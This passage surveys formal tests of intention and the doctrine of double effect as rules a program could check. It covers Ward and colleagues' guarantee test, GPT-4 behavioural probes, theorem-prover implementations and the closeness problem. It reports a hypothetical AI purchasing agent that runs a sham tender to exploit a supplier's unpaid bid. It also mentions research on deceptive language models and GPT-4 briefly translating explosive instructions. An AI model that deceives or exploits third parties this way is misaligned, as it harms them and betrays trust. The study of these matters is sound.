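Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use structural causal models and define intention in two steps. An agent *intends to affect* a variable if, once the variable is sure to take the value that the action would give it, some alternative is at least as good as the action. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of action a. The condition is

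EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a),

where a′ ranges over a chosen list of alternatives, the *reference set*.

Testing variables one at a time can miss outcomes that an agent intends. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb under a lunch table and gains 50 units of utility from each of two deaths, Rufus's and Sibella's. If either victim were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so a one-at-a-time test would find that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow O to belong to a larger set of variables that are fixed together. If both deaths are certain, Louis has no reason to plant the bomb, so the test counts both as intended. They also require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass the test. Otherwise, if Louis wanted only Rufus dead, the pair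 of deaths would still pass, and Sibella's would wrongly count as intended.

An agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect that variable, considers the value possible, and expects no other possible value to give more utility. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. Even if the patient dies, the surgeon intended the cure and not the death.

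Which outcomes an agent counts as intending can depend on which alternatives are in the reference set. Suppose Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund programme 1, which supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or programme 2, which supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs 1 to run, so he picks programme 1, which is worth 8. If programme 2 is in the reference set, guaranteeing support for 5 schools raises programme 2's value to 9, so by the test Daniel intends to help only schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he would give up programme 1 only if both the schools and the clinics would be supported anyway, so he intends to help both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that doing nothing is often a natural choice for the reference set, though they sometimes add the option that society would consider moral.

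The intentions this definition assigns also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a student studies, at a disutility of 1, to get good grades, worth 10, which lead to a job, also worth 10. Fixing the grades also fixes the job, so the grades alone form a minimal set. Fixing only the job would not stop her studying, because she would still want the grades. The definition therefore implies, oddly, that she intends to get the grades but not the job. If the model adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, she counts as intending both. In the loop case, if the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the bystander counts as intending the hit but not the death.

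### Guaranteeing the outcome anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Their basic idea is that an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother.

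Their full definition refers to *settings*. A setting assigns a value to every input that the model leaves to chance. An agent following a policy π intentionally causes the outcome of O in a given setting if

1. O belongs to a set of variables Y, and for each variable in Y there is a set of settings in which we fix its outcome, with the given setting among those for O;
2. some alternative policy in the reference set does at least as well as π once the variables in Y take, in those settings, the values they would have had under π;
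3. Y and the sets of settings are minimal, so that no smaller ones satisfy condition 2.

The definition uses settings to account for luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields, but sometimes a signal fails to arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to pick the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted without causing it. We don't need to fix that setting to make the spy's alternatives just as good, so the minimality condition excludes it.

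Minimality also excludes unwanted side effects. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no one of these would be enough to make her give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. If she were certain to get all three benefits even without giving, she would keep her money, so she intends all three. Also guaranteeing her a place on the mailing list would not change her decision, so she does not intend that.

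Ward and colleagues find two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about an outcome. It can count outcomes the agent cannot influence, and it can leave out the ones that explain the agent's choice. Their example is a recommender system that earns utility when a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest possible utility, though the system can do nothing to make this happen. Under the definition, the system intends only this outcome, because it is the best one possible, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations produce.

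The new definition fixes the first fault, since it can be proved that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under this definition, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. "Actual cause" here is Halpern's refined notion, which handles cases like Suzy and Billy. The definition fixes the second fault by no longer requiring that the outcome be the best possible. It does not solve the student case, because guaranteeing her grades still guarantees her job.

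### The guarantee test on Bea

Each of the purchasing agent's plans costs 1 and secures a discount worth 10, so its net value is 9. The only alternative is to do nothing, which is normally worth 0.

| Plan | Outcome guaranteed | Value of doing nothing | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham tender (worth 9) | The discount | 10 | Yes |
| | Bea's bid | 10 | Yes |
| | Bea's loss | 0 | No |
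| Bulk order (worth 9) | The discount | 10 | Yes |
| | The late delivery | 0 | No |
| | Bea's loss | 0 | No |

If Bea's bid were certain to arrive, the agent could do nothing and save the 1 it would have spent, because the bid would still put pressure on the supplier. If only her loss were certain, doing nothing would bring no discount. Her loss could still count as intended if it belonged to a larger minimal set. But any set that passes the test must contain the bid, the pressure on the supplier or the discount. Each of these passes alone, so a set that also contains her loss is not minimal.

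The test therefore distinguishes the two plans correctly. In the sham tender the agent intends something Bea does, whereas in the bulk order it intends nothing that involves her. The test also correctly counts her bid in the honest tender as intended, because the agent uses her there too. Whether it uses her *merely* as a means is a separate question. The agent does not intend her loss in either the sham tender or the bulk order, so a rule that forbade only intended harm would permit the sham tender.

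Another definition of intention gives the same results. The legal scholar Duff, whom *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes, holds that agents intend an effect if they would regard their action as a failure without it. The sham tender would have failed if Bea had not bid, but it would still have succeeded if she had somehow bid at no cost to herself.

The guarantee test also handles a case that the but-for test missed, in which the swindler has a second victim in reserve. If Bea had refused, the purchasing agent would have approached another firm, Carl's. Guaranteeing Bea's bid still makes doing nothing worth 10, so the agent intends her bid. But if a designer used Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version and added "send the same sham request to Carl" to the reference set, that option would already be worth 9 with nothing guaranteed. The smallest set of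 guaranteed outcomes that passes would then be the empty set, so under this version the agent would intend nothing.

A reference set can also be too small. The graph of the sham tender assumes that a bid automatically reaches the supplier. Suppose instead that the agent has to show it to the supplier. Then an agent that does nothing gets no discount, even if Bea's bid is guaranteed, and the test would find that the agent intends the pressure on the supplier but not the bid that creates it. To avoid this, the designer has to add the alternative "don't ask for a bid, but show any that arrives" to the reference set.

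The test has a larger gap because it covers only outcomes the agent causes. In Cohen's example, a woman moves so that a man shades her eyes. She intends the shade, but she did not cause the man to stand there, so on Ward and colleagues' definition she does not intend his presence. Yet she relies on his presence, which Kerstein's definition counts as use. Thomson's disappearance test would detect this use, because without the man there would be no shade. A program for detecting use therefore needs both tests.

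Large models are a practical problem because the number of sets to check grows very quickly with the size of the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding what an agent intends is, in the worst case, in a class of problems believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. If the agent acts for the sake of at most k outcomes, with k fixed in advance, the work grows only as a polynomial of degree k in the number of variables. They expect k to be small in practice.

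### Instrumental control incentives

The guarantee test is closely related to the instrumental control incentive that Everitt and colleagues defined. In symbols, an agent has such an incentive on O if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which

EU(the optimal policy) ≠ EU(the optimal policy, with O set as it would be under d).

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced this idea to replace a looser one that included all variables the agent would like to change, even those it couldn't.

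Ward and colleagues proved that the path criterion for these incentives also holds for intention: an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of O only if O lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. Such a path shows only that intention is possible, because for any graph that has one, *some* equations and probabilities make the agent intend an outcome of O. But a missing path rules intention out, so a program can use the graph as a first filter. It can rule out that the agent intends Bea's loss in either plan without any arithmetic, as long as the arrows show real causes. Everitt and colleagues give examples in which reading the incentives from a diagram that is causal only in a weaker sense gives wrong answers.

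An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive on an outcome without intending it. Suppose the law requires the company to invite bids, and breaking this law would cost it 10. Inviting bids costs 1, and a bid from Bea would also lower the supplier's price by 0.5, so the invitation is worth 10 + 0.5 − 1 = 9.5 more than doing nothing. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on Bea's bid because its utility would fall by 0.5 without it. But if the company were certain to avoid the penalty, inviting bids would cost 1 and gain only 0.5, so the agent would not invite anyone. The agent therefore intends to avoid the penalty but does not intend Bea's bid, even though it benefits from it.

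If the bid were worth 1.5, the invitation would be worth 10.5, and doing nothing would be worse even if it also avoided the penalty. The agent would then intend both to avoid the penalty and to get the bid. It intends the bid only if the bid is worth more than the invitation's cost, which is 1, so an agent whose actions cost very little intends almost every benefit it gets. This seems roughly right, but a small change in cost can change whether the agent is using Bea.

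### Inferring intention from behaviour

The calculations so far assume that we know the agent's utility function and its model of the world. We usually know neither for a trained system, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. A tester fixes the outcome in the system's actual environment and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and the sets of fixed variables and settings are minimal, the system behaviourally intends the outcome.

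They prove that the two definitions agree if the system chooses an optimal policy under every possible intervention and switches policies only for a strictly higher utility. No real system fully meets these conditions. The further a system is from meeting them, the less we can infer about its reasons from a change in its behaviour.

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end. Guaranteeing that it would get the coin did not change its behavior, so getting the coin was not its reason for running, or at least not a sufficient one. They did not check the coin in combination with every other outcome, which would have been infeasible.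 Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

They also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023 that much stronger models have since replaced. A user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended him to get help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead. When they also told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and so intended the means as well as the end.

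In a third test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the French text as instructions for C-4 until the user named the explosive. If so, the definition gives the wrong answer. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the added sentence changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

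Either way, the added sentence not only guaranteed an outcome but also gave GPT-4 information about the request. It is hard to change only one thing by adding a sentence to a prompt. A safer way to test a purchasing agent would be to put a genuine-looking bid from Bea in its files and see whether it still asks her for one.

Researchers still use and revise these definitions. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adopt Ward and colleagues' definition as a functional test of whether a system is designed to deceive, so they can avoid claims about its mind. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, prefers graded measures of agency and intention for systems that act under uncertainty. An investigator applies them after an accident by comparing what the system did with what happens in counterfactual versions of the situation. Cano Córdoba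 notes that no formal definition of intention is generally accepted.

Causal definitions have an advantage over many logics of intention, which imply that an agent who intends one thing also intends whatever is equivalent to it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that this principle is too strong even when the agent knows about the equivalence, because it turns side effects into intended effects. In the sham tender, the agent knows that Bea loses 3 exactly when she bids, so a logic with that principle would imply that the agent intends both her bid and her loss. The guarantee test separates the two because only the bid leads to the discount.

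### Side effects in law

Ashton lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent that would suit algorithms. For example, the agent must have had a choice and must have foreseen that its action could cause the result. Intent is judged by the agent's own beliefs at the time. The result need not happen or even be likely, since an assassin who takes a very long shot still intends to kill. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. Ward and colleagues condense the list to seven requirements and argue that their definition satisfies all but the requirement that agents can obliquely intend side effects.

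They deliberately leave out oblique intent, though it can matter a great deal for serious crimes. In a standard example, a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), assigns him a utility of 100 for the payout, 1 for going shopping instead of planting the bomb, and a negative amount k for the deaths. Planting the bomb is worth 100 + k. If the payout were guaranteed, he would go shopping and get 101, so he intends the payout. If only the deaths were guaranteed, going shopping would be worth 1 + k and he would still plant the bomb, so he does not directly intend the deaths, though an English court can still convict him of murder.

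Ashton adds a definition to cover such cases. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if, for some confidence threshold C between 0 and 1, either

- P(side effect, given the action) > C, or
- P(side effect, given the action and the agent's success) > C.

The second condition matters if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The deaths are then very unlikely, but they are certain if the man's plan succeeds, so he obliquely intends them.

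This definition does not help identify means, because Bea's loss is certain in both the bulk order and the sham tender, so the agent obliquely intends it in both. Ashton's definition of *direct* intent has a similar problem. It requires that the agent either aimed at the result or had an alternative less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the second condition as the one courts use when they cannot observe what the accused was thinking. Taken literally, though, it makes Bea's loss directly intended in the bulk order, because the agent could have chosen not to act. He admits that an autonomous vehicle planning by such a rule might never leave the garage.

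### More than one decision

Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision and leave longer sequences to future work. The definition can still cover many steps if choosing a policy is treated as one decision, but this assumes that the agent settles on the policy at the start.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks Bea for a bid in March, hoping to buy from her, and in April realizes that it could show the bid to its supplier instead. In March it did not intend to use her bid as leverage. By April the bid already exists, so it is not an effect of the April decision and cannot count as intended under the guarantee test. Neither decision fails the test, although the agent ends up using Bea's work in a way she never agreed to. A system that replans at every step could do this regularly.

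Ashton's definition of *ulterior* intent covers part of the problem. An agent has ulterior intent if it foresees a situation in which it would intentionally cause some result and has committed itself to doing so if that situation arises. The definition would apply to an agent that already plans in March to show the supplier any sufficiently low bid, but not to one that decides to do so only later. A checker would therefore have to examine each new use of what someone has already contributed.

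### Whether machines have intentions

All of this may seem misguided if AI systems cannot intend anything. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes from the philosopher John Searle the view that a mental state is directed at an object as it appears to a subject, which requires more than a structure that represents the object. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them. Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model may not do anything intentionally.

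The usual reply is that a checker needs only a functional notion of intention. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests calling a system an agent insofar as it adjusts its behaviour the way something with beliefs and goals would. The guarantee test fits this proposal because it checks only how a choice depends on its expected effects. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is good evidence that it really is one.

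Ashton points out that the law already recognizes crimes by corporations, and that crows in New Caledonia make hooks to pull grubs out of trees. Intention also doesn't seem to require explicit planning. On another of Duff's definitions, an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents* argues that systems that learn which actions earn reward without modeling the world could meet this definition, though it acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief".

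Some evidence also suggests that such descriptions are useful in practice. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict responses to new prompts. This worked well for highly capable models, which supports attributing beliefs to them. However, intention also requires goals.

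The functional reply is limited because behaviour depends on beliefs and goals together, so different combinations can explain the same conduct. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) stresses that we are often unsure of both in AI systems. A purchasing agent that asks Bea for a bid and then buys elsewhere may have wanted leverage, or it may have wrongly expected her bid to be the lowest. More tests can narrow the possibilities, but there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a system has.

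A goal may also come from outside the system. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments on how language models deceive when researchers give them an objective. None of the experiments could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own. The source of the goal matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for checking a plan. If a manager tells the purchasing agent to get the discount however it can, the sham tender still depends on Bea's bid, and a checker can reject it without knowing whose goal it serves.

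*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes researchers who describe AI behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires when their findings don't justify it. It also notes that a language model has no single identity and can play many roles. In the "banana" test, for example, a single line of instructions was enough to give GPT-4 a new goal. A behavioural test therefore shows what a model intends under the instructions used in the test, so a company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the instructions.

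## The doctrine of double effect as a rule a program can check

Besides defining intention, a rule must specify which effects an agent may not intend and what else must be true before it may act. The doctrine of double effect is such a rule, and several groups have implemented it in software. Unlike Kant's rule, which limits how an agent may use people, it limits how an agent may harm them. The footbridge case falls under both rules, since pushing the man uses him and kills him. A sham tender that refunded Bea's costs would fall only under Kant's, since it would use her without harming her.

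### The conditions and who defends them

Philosophers usually credit the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas. He argued that an act of self-defence can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker. The act is lawful if the defender intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a later version from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which has four conditions:

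1. The act itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, and would have to avoid it if the good effect were available without it.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die nearby. The terror bomber violates the second and third conditions, but the tactical bomber may satisfy all four if the target is important enough and he cannot destroy it in a less harmful way.

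Traditional Catholic applications of the doctrine treat the ban on intended killing as absolute. Secular defenders such as Quinn hold only that intended harm needs more justification than foreseen harm. Melissa Moschella's *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* argues that recent critics misjudge the doctrine because they detach it from the natural-law tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas. Scanlon, one of those critics, thinks that an agent's intentions show whether it deliberated well but not whether its action was permissible. If he is right, a program that checks whether actions are permissible doesn't need to examine intentions.

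Even defenders of the doctrine accept some harms that serve as a means. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist may probe a tooth to find out where it hurts. A program that applied the third condition literally would forbid both.

### A theorem prover for double effect

The most detailed attempt to automate the doctrine is by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. They use a logic that can express which facts hold at which times, which actions start or end them, and what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do. The program has a knowledge base of statements in this logic and a utility for each fact. A theorem prover then checks whether an action satisfies these conditions:

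- F1: No rule in the knowledge base forbids the action.
- F2: The utility of the facts the action starts, minus the utility of those it ends, exceeds a threshold γ when summed over every moment up to a chosen horizon.
- F3: The agent intends at least one good effect (F3a) and no bad effect (F3b).
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

F2 must still hold if we ignore the good effects the agent does not intend, so the agent cannot use those effects to justify a harm.

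They tested the program on two trolley cases. In both, a trolley is heading for two people. In the first case, the agent can switch it onto a second track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push a third person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5, so killing one to save two satisfies F2.

| | Switch the trolley | Push the third person |
|---|---|---|
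| Statements in the knowledge base | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F1 and F3 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| F4 | Satisfied (0.49 s) | Violated (0.055 s) |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

Checking F1 and F3 for both cases together took 0.57 seconds. But the cases are tiny, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that efficiency will become a problem because no procedure can settle every question in first-order logic. Their version also cannot handle uncertainty.

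Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put into the knowledge base that the agent ought to save the two people. The logic derives the agent's intention to save them from this obligation, so the program did not have to discover what the agent intended. Nothing in the knowledge base leads to an intention to kill the third person, so the push satisfies F3 just as the switch does, and only F4 separates the two cases.

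A checker for a real system would have to get the system's intentions from somewhere else. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They conclude that nobody can verify a complete black box this way, since asking it for its intentions means relying on its honesty. The guarantee test might supply some of the missing information.

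They also state a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way, which they interpret to mean that the action is unavoidable. They leave it out of the program because it needs a kind of counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute. The remaining conditions, F1 to F4, never compare an action with its alternatives. If there were a third track with nobody on it, the program would still permit switching the trolley onto the track with one person, although the traditional second condition forbids this. It would also permit the bulk order even if the purchasing agent could get the same discount without delaying Bea's delivery.

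### The deletion test

F4 needs a definition of "means". To find out whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the prover lists every person and object that the bad effect involves. It then deletes every statement that mentions any of them and checks whether the good effect still follows. If so, the bad effect was a side effect, and if not, it was a means. (The printed formula contains a slip. Read literally, it deletes the statements that do *not* mention those people and objects, but the explanation in words is clear.)

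In the switching case, deleting the third person changes nothing for the other two, because the trolley still turns away from them. In the pushing case, deleting the third person leaves nothing to stop the trolley. The test resembles Thomson's disappearance test.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is imperfect and give an example. If someone throws a stone at a window, deleting the stone leaves the window whole, as it should. But if someone hits the window with a bat, the hit involves both the bat and the window, so the prover deletes both, and there is no window left to break. The test gives the right answer, but for a bad reason. By the same reasoning, a fly that lands on the window just before the bat hits would count as a means to breaking the window.

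The same thing happens whenever one person bears a harm and also receives the benefit. A dentist's drilling hurts a patient and mends his tooth. The pain is a side effect, but the prover counts it as a means because deleting the patient also deletes the tooth, so F4 forbids the treatment.

### Other implementations, and a house that would not evacuate

Others had formalized the doctrine before Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. John Mikhail (2011) set it out with some symbolic notation, though Govindarajulu and Bringsjord judge his version not formal enough to automate. Berreby and colleagues (2015) and Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) implemented it in logic programming, where a program derives conclusions from facts and rules. Pereira and Saptawijaya use counterfactuals to decide whether a harm is a means, which Berreby and colleagues deliberately avoid. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel later extended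 judgments of this kind from single actions to whole plans, in which a harm at one step may serve a goal that the agent reaches several steps later.

Martin Bentzen (2016) defined the doctrine in causal terms, so that a harm is a means if it is a but-for cause of something good, meaning the good would not have happened without it. The designer assigns utilities to the variables and lists the intended consequences of each action by hand. This list is a weak point, because the psychologist Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. A designer may therefore build their own moral judgment of an action into the model without noticing.

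Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe smart-home software in which their group used Bentzen's definition. In their example, there is a fire at night, and people need the lights on to see their way out. Their safety has a utility of 10, and having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity. The program ruled out evacuating the house because having the lights on was a bad effect and also a but-for cause of everyone's safety, which made it a forbidden means.

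One lesson is that the rule needs a threshold, since the tradition was concerned with grave harms, not minor ones such as using electricity. Dennis and Fisher lean towards recording electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. People would be safe even if the lights used no electricity, so its use becomes a side effect, and the rule permits turning on the lights to keep people safe. But a designer could excuse a serious harm in the same way, by recording it as a further consequence of the event that produces the good effect.

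### The closeness problem

Philosophers have long known about this manoeuvre, which they call the closeness problem. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent intends only its ends and whatever its plan needs in order to reach them.
2. In nearly every case that the doctrine is supposed to forbid, the plan needs only some event very close to the harm, and not the harm itself.
3. So the agent does not intend the harm, however certain it is to follow.
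4. The doctrine's special ban covers only intended harm.
5. So the ban does not apply in nearly any of the cases it was meant for.

Fischer and colleagues quote Foot's classic example. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and traps a party of explorers behind him. Water is rising, and the explorers have a stick of dynamite. In one version, his head is outside the cave, so he would survive if they left him. The explorers say that they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that anyone who believes in the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse. She also admitted that it is hard to say how closely an event must be connected to someone's aim to count as part of that aim.

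Jonathan Bennett applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards. According to FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of “Closeness”*, Bennett and others conclude that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm is too arbitrary to excuse some harmful acts and condemn others. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) considers a "sophisticated" terror bomber like Bennett's, a case that also threatens humanitarian law's distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing.

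The doctrine's supporters often need the first premise themselves, though it is the natural one to attack. Jeff McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone who can stop a potentially lethal attack only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas hold that the defender may intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while foreseeing that this will kill him. If that death can be unintended, it is hard to see why the explorers must intend the death of the man in the cave. A notion of intention broad enough to cover the explorers would also cover the person with the flame-thrower.

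### Proposed repairs

Some defenders reply that an agent also intends any harm close enough to what its plan needs. Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows and the forbidden act to a target, and says this strategy broadens the arrows so that they hit more easily. It is difficult to define "close enough".

One suggestion is that pushing the man off the bridge and killing him are the same act under two descriptions. In a doctoral thesis, Markoc objects that this view sets no limit on how much can count as one act. If pressing a switch starts a chain of a hundred robots, and the last one pushes the man, then on this view pressing the switch and pushing the man are also one act. The tactical bomber's attack on the factory would presumably be the same act as killing the people next door. Another suggestion is that the agent intends whatever is causally certain to follow, but then the tactical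 bomber also intends the deaths, because the bombs are just as certain to kill.

A more promising test is whether the event that the plan needs *constitutes* the harm or only causes it. Being blown to pieces is a way of dying, whereas the deaths near the factory are a further effect of the explosion. This test would rule out the explorers' plan. It might also rule out the sham tender, since the 3 that Bea loses is largely the value of her work preparing a bid, and that work is what the agent wants from her. But it seems to miss the footbridge case, where the impact that stops the trolley causes the man's death instead of constituting it. Someone would also have to specify for the program which events constitute which harms, because the arrows in a causal model represent only causes.

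Another way to broaden intention is to look at what actually accomplishes the plan. In Pruss's *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a magnate hires you to enter his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. You say you meant to kill a mammal and that it made no difference to you that he was human. On this approach, what matters is that you carried out the plan by killing him. Similarly, the terror bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them.

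Delaney, in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, is more optimistic than most about the ordinary concept of intention and examines how far it supports using the doctrine consistently. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, replies that the doctrine does not need a criterion of closeness.

Other defenders accept the narrow notion of intention and change what the doctrine forbids. Quinn's direct agency means harming people by deliberately involving them in something that serves one's purpose, even if one does not intend the harm. The terror bomber meets this condition by deliberately involving the civilians in an explosion. In his reply to Joseph Boyle, Quinn argued that the extra wrong lies in subordinating victims to purposes that they rightfully reject or cannot rightfully accept. This brings the doctrine close to Kant's prohibition and raises the same difficulty of deciding which purposes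 a person could accept.

Quinn's version also classifies some cases oddly. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades involves himself in something harmful to serve his purpose, so his heroism counts as direct agency. Fischer and colleagues describe a bomber who wants to demoralize enemy leaders with an optical illusion. His plane produces the illusion as it begins its final approach to a city, then automatically drops its bombs. The plan needs only the illusion, so he seems not to involve the civilians in anything, which would make his agency indirect. Yet killing them this way is surely no easier to justify than ordinary terror bombing.

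In another of their examples, a bomb is about to destroy some valuable books in a library. We could ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away from the books, foreseeing that it will probably kill her. Or we could carry it to the table where she is working and run. Only the first plan uses her, but Fischer and colleagues think the two are equally hard to justify. They suggest that the second is so objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose.

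Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless nevertheless built on Quinn's distinction to defend a secular version of the doctrine in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014). A comparative rule like Quinn's would be easy to add to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program by replacing F4 with a higher threshold γ for harms that come through direct agency. But the rule would then no longer be a constraint like Kant's.

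Nelkin and Rickless (2015) surveyed the proposed solutions to the closeness problem and found that they fall short. In *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, Lee (2025) argues that the problem's strongest form may be a dilemma that combines two existing versions of the objection, and that nobody has solved it.

### The loop case and triple effect

Closeness also affects the result a program gives for the loop case, where a heavy worker's body stops the trolley before it can loop back to the five. The removal method of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues implies that the bystander intends the trolley to hit the worker, because turning it would save nobody if it missed him. It also implies that she does not intend his death, because she would still turn the trolley if he survived.

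A rule against intending deaths would therefore permit turning the trolley onto the loop, while a rule against intending that a trolley hit someone would forbid it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that an intention to harm may explain why people find turning the trolley onto the loop less permissible than turning it onto the side track. This explanation works only if the hit itself counts as the harm.

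The philosopher Frances Kamm denies that the bystander has to intend even the hit. Her *doctrine of triple effect* distinguishes effects that an agent acts *in order to* bring about from effects *because of which* it acts, and only the first kind count as intended. In her example, a host wants to give a party for fun but would not do so if she had to clean up alone. She goes ahead *because* she expects her guests to feel indebted and help, but she does not give the party *in order to* make them feel indebted.

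In the loop case, this means the bystander turns the trolley in order to stop it from hitting the five head-on. Turning it creates a new danger, because it could come round and hit them from the other side. She goes ahead because the worker's body will remove this danger. Michael Otsuka objects that she must intend the trolley to hit the worker, since otherwise she would have no reason to turn it. Kamm replies that someone who intended this would be prepared to bring it about in another way if the trolley missed, and the bystander need not be. Markoc finds this reply weak because intentions can be conditional. The bystander might intend the trolley to hit the worker the first time without being committed to trying again.

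Two of the formal tests of intention happen to differ in the way Kamm describes. If we remove the guests' sense of debt from a model of the party, the host cancels, so the removal method counts that feeling as intended. The guarantee test counts it as unintended, because the host would still give the party for fun even if the guests were certain to feel indebted without one.

What the guarantee test implies about the loop depends on the equations. A modeller who agrees with Kamm might write:

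- The trolley hits the five head-on unless the bystander turns it.
- The trolley hits the five from behind if the bystander turns it and it misses the worker.

Suppose we guarantee that the trolley hits the worker, and the bystander does nothing. The trolley still hits the five head-on and kills them, so the guarantee gives her no reason to leave the switch alone, and she does not intend the hit. Another modeller might write a single equation in which the trolley stops, and the five live, whenever it hits the worker. Under this model, guaranteeing the hit saves the five without her help, so she does intend it. The test cannot settle the dispute between Kamm and Otsuka because the modeller has to take a side before running it.

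Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their version of double effect subsumes triple effect. This is true only in the sense that their program is stricter. Kamm's doctrine is supposed to permit the turn at the loop, but F4 forbids it, because the five die if the prover deletes the worker. To implement triple effect, a programmer would have to drop F4 and rely on F3b. The program would then also permit pushing the third person in front of the trolley, because that action violated only F4.

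In *Failures of Just War Theory*, Kamm also criticizes double effect's ban on intending harm and considers cases in which she thinks even terror bombing is permissible.

### Deleting the person instead of the harm

In the sham tender, Bea's loss is not a but-for cause of the discount, so the plan passes Bentzen's test. But this verdict depends on where the designer attached the −3. The plan would have failed if the designer had attached it to the bid itself, as the smart home's designers did with the lights.

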